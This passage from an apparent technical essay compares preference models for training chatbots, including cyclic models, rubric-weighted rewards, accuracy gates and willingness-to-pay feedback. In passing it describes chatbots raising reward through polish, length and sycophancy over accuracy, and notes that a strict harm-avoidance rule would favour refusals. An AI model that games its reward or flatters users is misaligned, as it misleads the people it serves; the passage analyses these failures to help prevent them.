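Zhang and colleagues also tested cycles directly, using data from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI had rated on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where, for instance, A was rated higher than B on honesty, B higher than C on helpfulness, and C higher than A on honesty. They then labelled A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each based on a different combination of criteria.

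The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the labels in all four cyclic datasets. Bradley-Terry predicted between 61.6% and 62.9% in three of them and 50.0% in the other. No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the highest accuracy Bradley-Terry could reach is 67%, and three of its four results come close to that. Zhang and colleagues liken its performance to random guessing, which understates those three results.

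The 100% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues trained the model for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and measured accuracy on the same dataset, although they say they used different comparison pairs. The result shows that the model can represent attribute-switching, but not whether it would recognise a cycle in responses to new prompts.

The dataset also doesn't show that raters switch attributes. The ratings on any one criterion are numbers, so they put the responses in order. The cycles appear only because the researchers changed the criterion from pair to pair and kept the triples where this produced a cycle. The same method could produce cycles from film reviews or school reports. A rater who weighed honesty and helpfulness together, or who always put honesty first, would not have given any of these triples cyclic labels.

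### Adding a scalar score

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. With only two numbers per response, the model can't represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. The two numbers define an arrow, and a response beats only those whose arrows lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its own. For the fourth response to beat the other three, their arrows must all lie within that half-turn. But then the three can be put in an order where each beats those after it, so they can't form a cycle.

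Four numbers per response are enough for that example. However, Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed embedding length, some more complicated cycle can't be represented together with a dominant response. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which the embeddings can grow with the number of responses.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

log-odds of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + (skew-symmetric product of the embeddings).

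A dominant response now needs only a high enough r to outweigh the second term. The Blade-Chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016 for games and other match-ups, already had a version with the same two parts. Huang and colleagues' contribution is to attach them to a language model and let the prompt control the strength of the cyclic part.

In a synthetic test with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle and a fourth preferred to all three, the hybrid model learned faster than the General Preference Model and became more accurate. Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on real preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the right response from four.

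| Model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, two numbers and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |

With Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid model scores 1.23 percentage points higher than the best General Preference Model and 1.70 points higher than Bradley-Terry. The General Preference Model leads Bradley-Terry by only 0.47 points with Gemma, compared with more than seven on the older benchmark. With Llama, it has no lead over Bradley-Terry.

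It isn't clear that a difference of 1.23 points is important. Removing the prompt-dependent control from the Gemma version lowers its score by 1.14 points, and removing a constraint on the embeddings from a larger Llama version raises its score by 0.58, so these design details matter about as much as the cyclic term. Huang and colleagues also emphasize the hybrid model's results on prompts with several equally good answers, where it scores 39.22% with Gemma against 37.25% for Bradley-Terry. That difference is probably two prompts, because all the percentages in that category are multiples of 1/102.

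Preferences can have a cyclic term without forming a cycle, so the term doesn't measure how circular they are. Singh and Davidov show this in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, where they split preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. In the earlier example of elimination by aspects, the log-odds are 0.51 for X over Y, 0.04 for Y over Z and 0.18 for X over Z, so there is no cycle. Scores of 0.23 for X, −0.16 for Y and −0.07 for Z account for 0.39, −0.08 and 0.30 of these, which leaves a cyclic term of 0.12 in favour of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

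With both parts, the model gets all three rates right. The scalar part alone ranks Z above Y, as Bradley-Terry does. A developer who trained such a model but kept only the scalar score for convenience would reintroduce the original error.

### Learning a rule for each attribute

The embeddings do not reveal which attributes raters care about. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, aim for a model that resembles the way people decide. It first applies a learned rule to each feature, such as a threshold or diminishing returns, and then adds up the results:

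log-odds of x over y = Σ [hₖ(xₖ) − hₖ(yₖ)].

The function hₖ converts the value of feature k into points. In some versions its shape can depend on one other feature.

Cousins and colleagues tested it on choices about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. In one study, 15 participants saw each patient's number of dependants, expected gain in years of life, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In the other, 40 participants saw five features, including years on the waiting list. On average, participants made between 330 and 383 usable choices. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest.

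| Model | Accuracy, 15 participants | Accuracy, 40 participants |
|---|---|---|
| A learned rule for each feature | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Bradley-Terry" baseline | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The Bradley-Terry baseline probably reached only 0.78 because it computed scores with a two-layer neural network, which had only a couple of hundred choices per person to learn from. The Bradley-Terry model itself is almost certainly not the problem, since the logistic regression reached 0.89 and is also a Bradley-Terry model. It used the differences between the two patients' features, which is equivalent to scoring each patient with a weighted sum.

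The relevant gap is between 0.89 and 0.90, and there is none in the smaller study, so a plain weighted sum predicted these choices about as well as a model with a special rule for each feature. This doesn't show that participants weighed all the features, because weighted sums can also reproduce lexicographic choices. Most of the features also took only three values, which leaves little room for a curve to differ from a straight line. Some of the remaining 10% is presumably inconsistency that no model could predict.

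The learned rules are more useful for describing choices than for predicting them. For one participant, having any dependants mattered much more than how many, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression captured neither pattern, although its accuracy was only slightly lower (0.76 against 0.78). Chatbot responses don't come with a comparable list of features, but asking raters to score attributes would provide one.

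Although the fitted model accounts for heuristics, it still subtracts one score from another. It can't produce a cycle or violate strong stochastic transitivity, so it excludes both the lexicographic semiorder and the typical pattern of elimination by aspects. One of its axioms rules them out by requiring that the rates at which a person chooses A over B and B over C determine the rate at which they choose A over C. Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes break such axioms and regard the model as closer to an ideal version of how a person decides.

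They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules. The model predicted the two lexicographic ones better than logistic regression did. The exception among the five was the one who used tallying, which can produce cycles that no sum of points can match.

### Harder fitting

Allowing cycles can make a model harder to fit. When each option has one free score, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, which measures how well the scores explain the data, is concave. An algorithm that keeps improving the fit will therefore reach the best one instead of getting stuck at a worse one. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce intransitive preferences.

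In a condensed version of their proof, let f(a, b) be the chance that an option with parameters a beats an option with parameters b, and suppose that ln f is concave. If A, B and C form a cycle, then f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above 0.5. The average of the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) is (m, m), where m = (a + b + c)/3. Because ln f is concave, f(m, m) is at least the geometric mean of the three rates, so it is above 0.5. But f(m, m) is the chance that an option beats an identical copy of itself, which must be 0.5, so ln f cannot be concave if the model allows cycles.

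"No parametric model" is a little too broad. The salient-feature model can produce cycles and has a concave log-likelihood, and Bower and Balzano note that the theorem does not cover it. The theorem applies to models that estimate separate parameters for each option. The salient-feature model takes the options' features as known and estimates only a set of weights shared by all options.

Losing a concave log-likelihood matters little for chatbots, because a neural reward model's log-likelihood is not concave in the network's parameters even under Bradley-Terry. Makhijani and Ugander also fitted three kinds of intransitive model from five starting points each, and the five fits of each model were almost equally good.

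### Mistaking noise for cycles

A model that can represent cycles can also overfit, by learning cycles that are only noise.

Nine responses to a prompt have 36 pairwise log-odds. Scoring each response provides only eight free parameters for fitting them, since only the differences between scores matter, which leaves 28 dimensions for a cyclic term to fit. If raters judge each pair once and choose by coin toss, about 21 of the 84 triples will be circular, and a flexible enough model will fit them all as if they were real preferences.

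Makhijani and Ugander compared several models on nine datasets, most of which contained very few cycles. In a dataset of ratings of 100 jokes, 90 of the 161,700 triples were circular. The Blade-Chest model predicted 142. Their own model, a noisy form of tallying in which an option wins if it is ahead on at least two of three learned attributes, predicted 49. It had the same number of parameters as Blade-Chest and a prediction error about a third lower. Cycles were most common in a video game, *Super Street Fighter IV*, where 476 of 6,545 triples of characters (7%) were circular, and in one election, where 18 of 286 triples of candidates (6%) were.

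To avoid needless cycles, Singh and Davidov start with a set of scores and add three-option cycles one at a time, as needed to fit the data. This works for a fixed list of options with enough comparisons. Reward models have to judge texts that nobody has compared, so developers would instead have to check whether the cyclic term improves predictions on prompts held back from training.

### Training a chatbot when no response is best

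Even a perfect model of circular preferences doesn't determine which response a chatbot should give, because a cycle has no best response. The usual solution comes from game theory, and Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues' *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with introducing it to chatbot training.

Imagine two chatbots that answer the same prompt, with a rater picking the winner. Each chatbot can mix its responses, giving A some of the time and B or C the rest. Training looks for the mixture π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

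maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which always exists. Because the game is symmetric, no opponent can beat the solution more than half the time.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. The equilibrium strategy gives A one sixth of the time, B one third and C half. Against this mix, an opponent that always gives the same response wins 50% of the time, whichever response it chooses. Bradley-Terry scores would tie A and C for first place, but a chatbot that split its answers evenly between A and C would lose 60% of the time to one that always gave C.

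The method also helps when preferences contain no cycles. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. In the earlier example with the misspelled draft, equilibrium training would select response R, which beats both drafts, even though Bradley-Terry scores draft D higher.

The equilibrium does not, however, protect minorities. If one response wins every comparison by 51% to 49%, the chatbot always gives that response, unless a penalty keeps it near its starting point. When a cycle comes from pooling equal numbers of raters who judge by accuracy, clarity or brevity, the chatbot gives each group's favourite a third of the time, so whether users get the kind of answer they prefer depends on chance.

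In practice, the chatbot competes against itself during training. It writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the frequent winners more likely before the next round. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both prove that this process approaches an equilibrium, but their guarantees apply to the average of all the successive versions of the chatbot. Developers normally release the last version, and when preferences form a cycle, the response it favors can keep changing as training continues.

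The results so far are mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play in four setups, using either the General Preference Model or Bradley-Terry to judge the responses. The final chatbots trained with the General Preference Model beat a reference chatbot 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry. But they also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower.

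Huang and colleagues' best chatbot had a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points above the same method with a fixed preference model. Their version reweights the two parts of the hybrid model during training, multiplying the scalar part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, and by the third it has a weight of 0.42, against 1.58 for the scalar part. The method that produced the improvement thus gave more weight to the ordinary scalar score than to the cyclic part.

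### Several orderings instead of one cycle

When cycles come from pooling people with different priorities, a more natural remedy is to model the separate priorities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(A over B) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · BTₖ(A over B) ].

Each ordering k applies to a share πₖ of the choices and has its own scores, which give the Bradley-Terry rate BTₖ. Within that share, a fraction αₖ of choices are coin tosses. The mixture can contain a cycle even though no single ordering does.

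Chawla and colleagues mainly studied choices made by language models. Seven models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did. The effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to orderings with small shares, ranged from one to almost five. For human choices about the runaway car, it was about 2.6.

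This doesn't establish that several orderings exist. Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering by testing for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but elimination by aspects produces such violations with one fixed set of weights. They mention comparison on several dimensions and correlated noise as other possible explanations, but pursue only the mixture.

Strong cycles would help distinguish the two accounts. Any mixture of orderings satisfies the triangle inequality, so the three preference rates in a cycle can average at most two thirds. In the salient-feature example, each rate is 88%, which the General Preference Model could reproduce but no mixture of orderings could. Rates that average below two thirds are compatible with either account.

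Records of who made each choice would also help. If different raters use different orderings, each rater's choices should mostly follow one ordering, and a developer could fit a separate score for each group. A user who cares most about accuracy would then get the accurate kettle instructions every time, instead of one time in three. If every rater moves between orderings, grouping the raters won't help, and the developer still has to decide how to combine the scores.

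## Asking raters about attributes directly

The alternatives to Bradley-Terry are all meant to fit pairwise choices better. A developer could instead ask raters about attributes directly. One reason is the *prominence effect*: people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they work out how much of one attribute would make up for another.

### Choosing and matching

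In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people about two road-safety programmes. Programme X would limit casualties to 500 a year and cost $55 million, while programme Y would limit them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked X. Other participants did a *matching task*, in which they filled in a missing number to make the programmes equally good. Someone who answers that X would have to cost $40 million to be as good as Y must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. The matching answers implied that only about 4% preferred X.

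Another of their problems is closer to rating chatbot responses. Participants considered two candidates for an engineering job, knowing that technical knowledge mattered more than human relations. One candidate scored 86 for knowledge and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. About two thirds chose the more knowledgeable candidate, but matching implied that only about a third preferred that candidate.

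Tversky and colleagues explain the difference with weights that depend on the task. Suppose response A leads B by two marks on accuracy and trails by five on clarity. If the rater treats a mark of accuracy as worth two marks of clarity in a matching task, B wins 5 to 4. If the rater treats it as worth three when choosing, A wins 6 to 5. The rater trades accuracy against clarity in both tasks, so the prominence effect alone doesn't show that people choose by a non-compensatory rule.

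Pairwise comparison does seem to push raters towards a single attribute. A rater can choose between two responses just by deciding that one is more accurate, but that judgement isn't enough for a matching task, where people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* tested several kinds of question and found evidence for this explanation. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they did a matching task or put a monetary value on each option. Rating scales fell in between. Asking raters whether a response is "slightly better" or "much better" may therefore do little to reduce this tendency.

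A more recent study, Persson's *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, found a very large effect. Participants adjusted treatments until they considered them equally good, then chose between them. Members of the public chose the treatment with the lower health risk 92% of the time, and experts did so 84% of the time. But Tversky and colleagues had considered this design inconclusive, because people who are indifferent still have to pick something and may use the more important attribute only to break the tie.

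All these studies gave participants a short list of attributes, often with numbers. A rater reading two long responses has to find the attributes first. This could weaken the effect, or it could make a single obvious difference even more decisive.

### Marking attributes and combining the marks

A developer can have raters score each response on attributes such as accuracy and clarity, then combine the scores with a formula, instead of asking raters which response is better. The formula, rather than the rater, determines how much each attribute counts. A *rubric* is a list of such attributes with instructions for scoring them.

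Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a large rubric from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its Claude models should behave. It has 329 items, of which they used 89 in their experiments. A language model scored responses on each item and separately ranked them according to the whole document. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a reward of the form

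r = β₁ × (score on item 1) + β₂ × (score on item 2) + …

choosing the weights β that best explained the rankings. The fitting method treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response and then of the best of those left, and applies Bradley-Terry's extension to larger sets.

These weights are still fitted to choices, so if a judge gives the leading attribute extra weight when choosing, the fitted weights will include that extra weight. But a developer can inspect a weighted sum and correct it. When Google's Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the document discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty. After training, the chatbot's feedback on a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

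The rubric also includes questions that a rater can't answer by looking at two responses, such as whether praise for a poem is sincere or sycophantic. The grader therefore gets a new response to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether its verdict on the poem changes.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, all three chatbots they trained became more helpful and more harmful. A developer who doesn't want that tradeoff can use a *gate*, a minimum standard that each response must meet. A response that fails the gate can't beat one that passes, however good its other qualities are.

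For the two kettle responses, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, suppose a response needs at least 8 for accuracy to pass. One way to build the gate is to add 10 points to the score of every response that passes.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Weighted sum | Score with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but muddled | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| B: clear, wrong soaking time | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

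The weighted sum ranks B first, while the gated score ranks A first. The difference matters even more in reinforcement learning. If both responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 1, a chatbot trained on the weighted sum gives B about twice as often as A. One trained on the gated score gives A about ten thousand times as often as B.

A gate also differs from a strict lexicographic rule. If someone improves B's soaking time enough for B to score 8 for accuracy, B passes and its weighted sum rises to 7.8. B then beats A, although A is still more accurate.

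Each response passes or fails a gate regardless of what it is compared with, so a gate can't produce cycles as the threshold in a lexicographic semiorder can. As the table shows, a gate needs only one score per response, so an ordinary reward model can represent it.

### When accuracy should come first

A developer may want raters to look at accuracy and stop there. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, put instruction following and correctness ahead of formatting and clarity. Much of the worry about attribute-ordered judgement assumes instead that raters should weigh every attribute, and that stopping at accuracy is a shortcut.

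It makes sense to put accuracy before clarity, because someone who gets a muddled answer can see the problem and ask for a clearer one, but someone who gets the wrong soaking time probably won't notice, since they asked because they didn't know. Clear writing can also make a wrong answer worse, because people are more likely to follow it. A weighted sum can't account for this, since it adds the same amount for clarity whether or not the facts are right.

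Letting polish make up for errors can also cause a problem in training, because a chatbot can then raise its score by improving polish instead of accuracy, and polish will often be easier to improve. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) cites research showing that preference-based measures often reward length, style and sycophancy, sometimes while factual errors and safety problems remain.

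On this view, a reward model has failed if clarity can outweigh accuracy in its scores, even if it predicts the choices of raters who make the same trade-off. If raters do put accuracy first, the developer should want the reward model to reproduce that priority.

Even then, pairwise clicks are a poor way to convey the priority, because a strict lexicographic rater's clicks don't show the size of the differences. A developer who already knows that accuracy comes first can put that in the formula and ask raters only how accurate each response is.

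Strict priority can favour unhelpful responses, though. Gaebler and colleagues included some settings with an infinite weight on helpfulness, political lean or sycophancy. They implemented these as a lexicographic rule, which keeps the responses with the best score on the chosen criterion and then uses the rest of the reward to choose among them. If a developer did the same for avoiding harm, a refusal would often win, because a refusal can hardly be harmful. Putting accuracy strictly first could also favour responses that say very little. A gate avoids much of this problem, because a response gains nothing from being more cautious once it has passed.

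Both rules depend on accurate marks. Gaebler and colleagues note that even a large penalty on sycophancy can favour the more sycophantic response if the grader scores that response as less sycophantic. With a gate, grading errors matter mostly near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 8 and a grader's accuracy marks are equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high, a response that deserves 8 fails a third of the time and one that deserves 9 always passes.

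Raters may also disagree about those marks, just as the AI judges in Cao and colleagues' study often disagreed about factual accuracy. Separate marks make such disagreements visible but don't show who is right.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detailed rubric gives better judgements than asking which response is better. They used 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels of quality, with instructions that set six attributes, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level using a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three in pairs.

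| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order. Tied rubric scores count as half in the middle row.)

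The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each has a 67% chance of favouring the higher level, and their judgements are independent, a majority will favour it about 93% of the time. Pooling their judgements can therefore produce a nearly perfect order even when each lawyer is only modestly accurate. Pooling rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric measures something other than the intended qualities, because more scores only make that measurement more precise.

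This seems to have happened to some extent. Responses from different levels earned the same score on about three quarters of the criteria. A rubric that checks for particular legal points won't reward deeper analysis of them unless it also has a criterion for depth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might do better.

Length is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the higher-level response was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. To separate level from length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker response rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent response's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

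Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. They assume that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent responses' advantage. If length had no effect, they would win 57% of comparisons, which isn't much better than the rubrics' 54.2%. But the two figures come from different sets of judgements, and the assumption may not hold. Longer legal work can be more thorough, and the rewriting may have changed the quality of the weaker responses.

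The size of the length difference didn't seem to matter. Lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in word count, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If each extra word added the same amount to a response's score, a larger difference should have had a larger effect. The lawyers may instead have noticed only which response was longer, as someone tallying would. This is suggestive at best, because the responses also differed in other ways.

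More experienced lawyers were also less likely to agree with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years of practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by length, or perhaps the intended order doesn't quite match what they mean by quality.

All six qualities rose and fell together in *JudgmentBench*, so the lawyers never had to choose between a precise response and a clear one. This is the study's biggest limitation for deciding between a weighted sum and a gate. It is still good evidence against assuming that an expert rubric will outperform a simple comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested responses with mixed qualities on AI graders, and comparisons again did better, but they didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

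### Scores and comparisons from AI judges

A study of AI judges seems to suggest the opposite. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared pairwise judgements with *pointwise* ones, in which the judge sees a single response and scores it from 1 to 7. They took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the preference about 35% of the time with pairwise judgements and about 9% of the time with pointwise ones. The judges were four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now fairly old.

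A low reversal rate isn't always good, since a judge that ignored the responses would never reverse its decision. Another of their tests partly addresses this problem, using pairs of responses they wrote to follow the same formatting instructions equally well but differ in style. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the correct answer was always a tie. Scores given to each response separately tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but the judges chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons, although they had that option.

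A lexicographic rater, who considers a second attribute only when two responses tie on the most important one, would behave like the pairwise judges, because a confident tone may break the tie. Forcing raters to choose between equally accurate responses therefore produces data about style, even if every rater puts accuracy first.

The two studies can be reconciled, since both suggest that comparison makes judges more sensitive to differences. This sensitivity helps in Yang and colleagues' study, which counts the longer response as better in nearly every pair, but hurts in Tripathi and colleagues' study, which counts wordiness as a distraction. Developers have reason to use comparisons to detect subtle differences in overall quality, and separate scores to measure a single attribute.

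### Asking how much better

Researchers can also ask raters how large the difference between two responses is. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Economists call this amount *willingness to pay*. It is a form of *cardinal* feedback, in which the sizes of the numbers are meaningful as well as their order.

Whitfill and Slocum start with a choice between two chatbots, compared on three prompts. Chatbot A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 points to the user. Chatbot B gives slightly more polished answers on the other two, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always pick the best available chatbot if it learns only which response is better, because the same choices can reflect very different amounts of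 value to the user.

Choice rates don't reveal these values either. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected response whether the correction fixes a spelling mistake or a dangerous medical error, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns both corrections about the same difference in score.

Whitfill and Slocum fit the reward to the payments directly. If a rater would pay w to move from response y to response y′, the loss is

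loss = [r(y′) − r(y) − w]².

If an accuracy-first rater compares three responses with marks of 9, 8 and 1, payments of $1 for the step from 8 to 9 and $7 for the step from 1 to 8 would give score gaps of 1 and 7, while the rater's clicks alone would give two equal gaps.

Five labelers gave such values for more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that this took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. Models trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than models trained on the choices. That comparison favours the models trained on payments, because they were trained to make that prediction. But chatbots trained on the payments also did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chatbot quality.

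The payments were hypothetical, and people differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each labeler's answers. The method can't fit a cycle either, since each response still gets one score. Their proof assumes that preferences are transitive, which rules out cycles.

The prominence effect is that people favour the most important attribute less when they state monetary values than when they choose. Payments might therefore give clarity more influence over the reward than choices do. A developer who wants raters to consider everything would welcome that, but one who wants accuracy to come first would have to add a gate or some other priority rule.

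### Rewards in order of priority

A single score can put any finite set of responses in lexicographic order if the weights on the attributes are far enough apart. A single score is no longer enough when outcomes are uncertain, as they are for an AI system that takes many steps to complete a task. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out when such a system needs more than one number.

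Suppose a system earns 10 points for doing a job well and 1 point for doing it adequately, but doing it well carries a small risk of disaster. If a disaster loses 1,000 points, trying to do the job well earns 10 − 1,010p points on average, where p is the chance of disaster. That is more than 1 point whenever p is below about 0.9%. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.0009%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

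Under the stricter requirement, which Shakerinava and colleagues call *Safety First*, any chance of the disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. No single reward can meet this requirement if the system maximises its average reward and prefers some safe options to others.

The requirement breaks an assumption of standard utility theory called *continuity*. Continuity means that if a person prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Let p be the job done well, q the job done adequately and r the disaster. Under Safety First, any mixture that includes the disaster is worse than q, and p alone is better than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

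In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that a list of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy the standard assumptions other than continuity. The person compares options by the average of the first utility, and goes on to the next only if there is an exact tie. Safety First needs only two entries, the chance of avoiding disaster and the expected reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. If past events don't affect preferences about the future, the value of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

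u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(τ).

Here u and r are lists of numbers, and the matrix Γ(e) acts as a discount factor. Its form lets future safety affect the value of the lower-priority entries but prevents future performance from affecting the safety entry.

Strict priority among attributes is hard to use with estimates. An accuracy-first system would rank a response with a 1.0% chance of an error above one with a 1.1% chance, however much clearer the second was. Estimated probabilities almost never tie, so clarity would hardly ever affect the ranking.

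Shakerinava and colleagues mention one remedy, from a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues, which allows some slack on each objective before moving to the next. In pairwise comparisons, this slack works like Tversky's threshold and can bring back cycles. A fixed limit, such as an error probability below 2%, can't cause cycles because it applies to each response separately, like the accuracy gate. But it lets the system raise the error probability to almost 2% if that makes the writing clearer.
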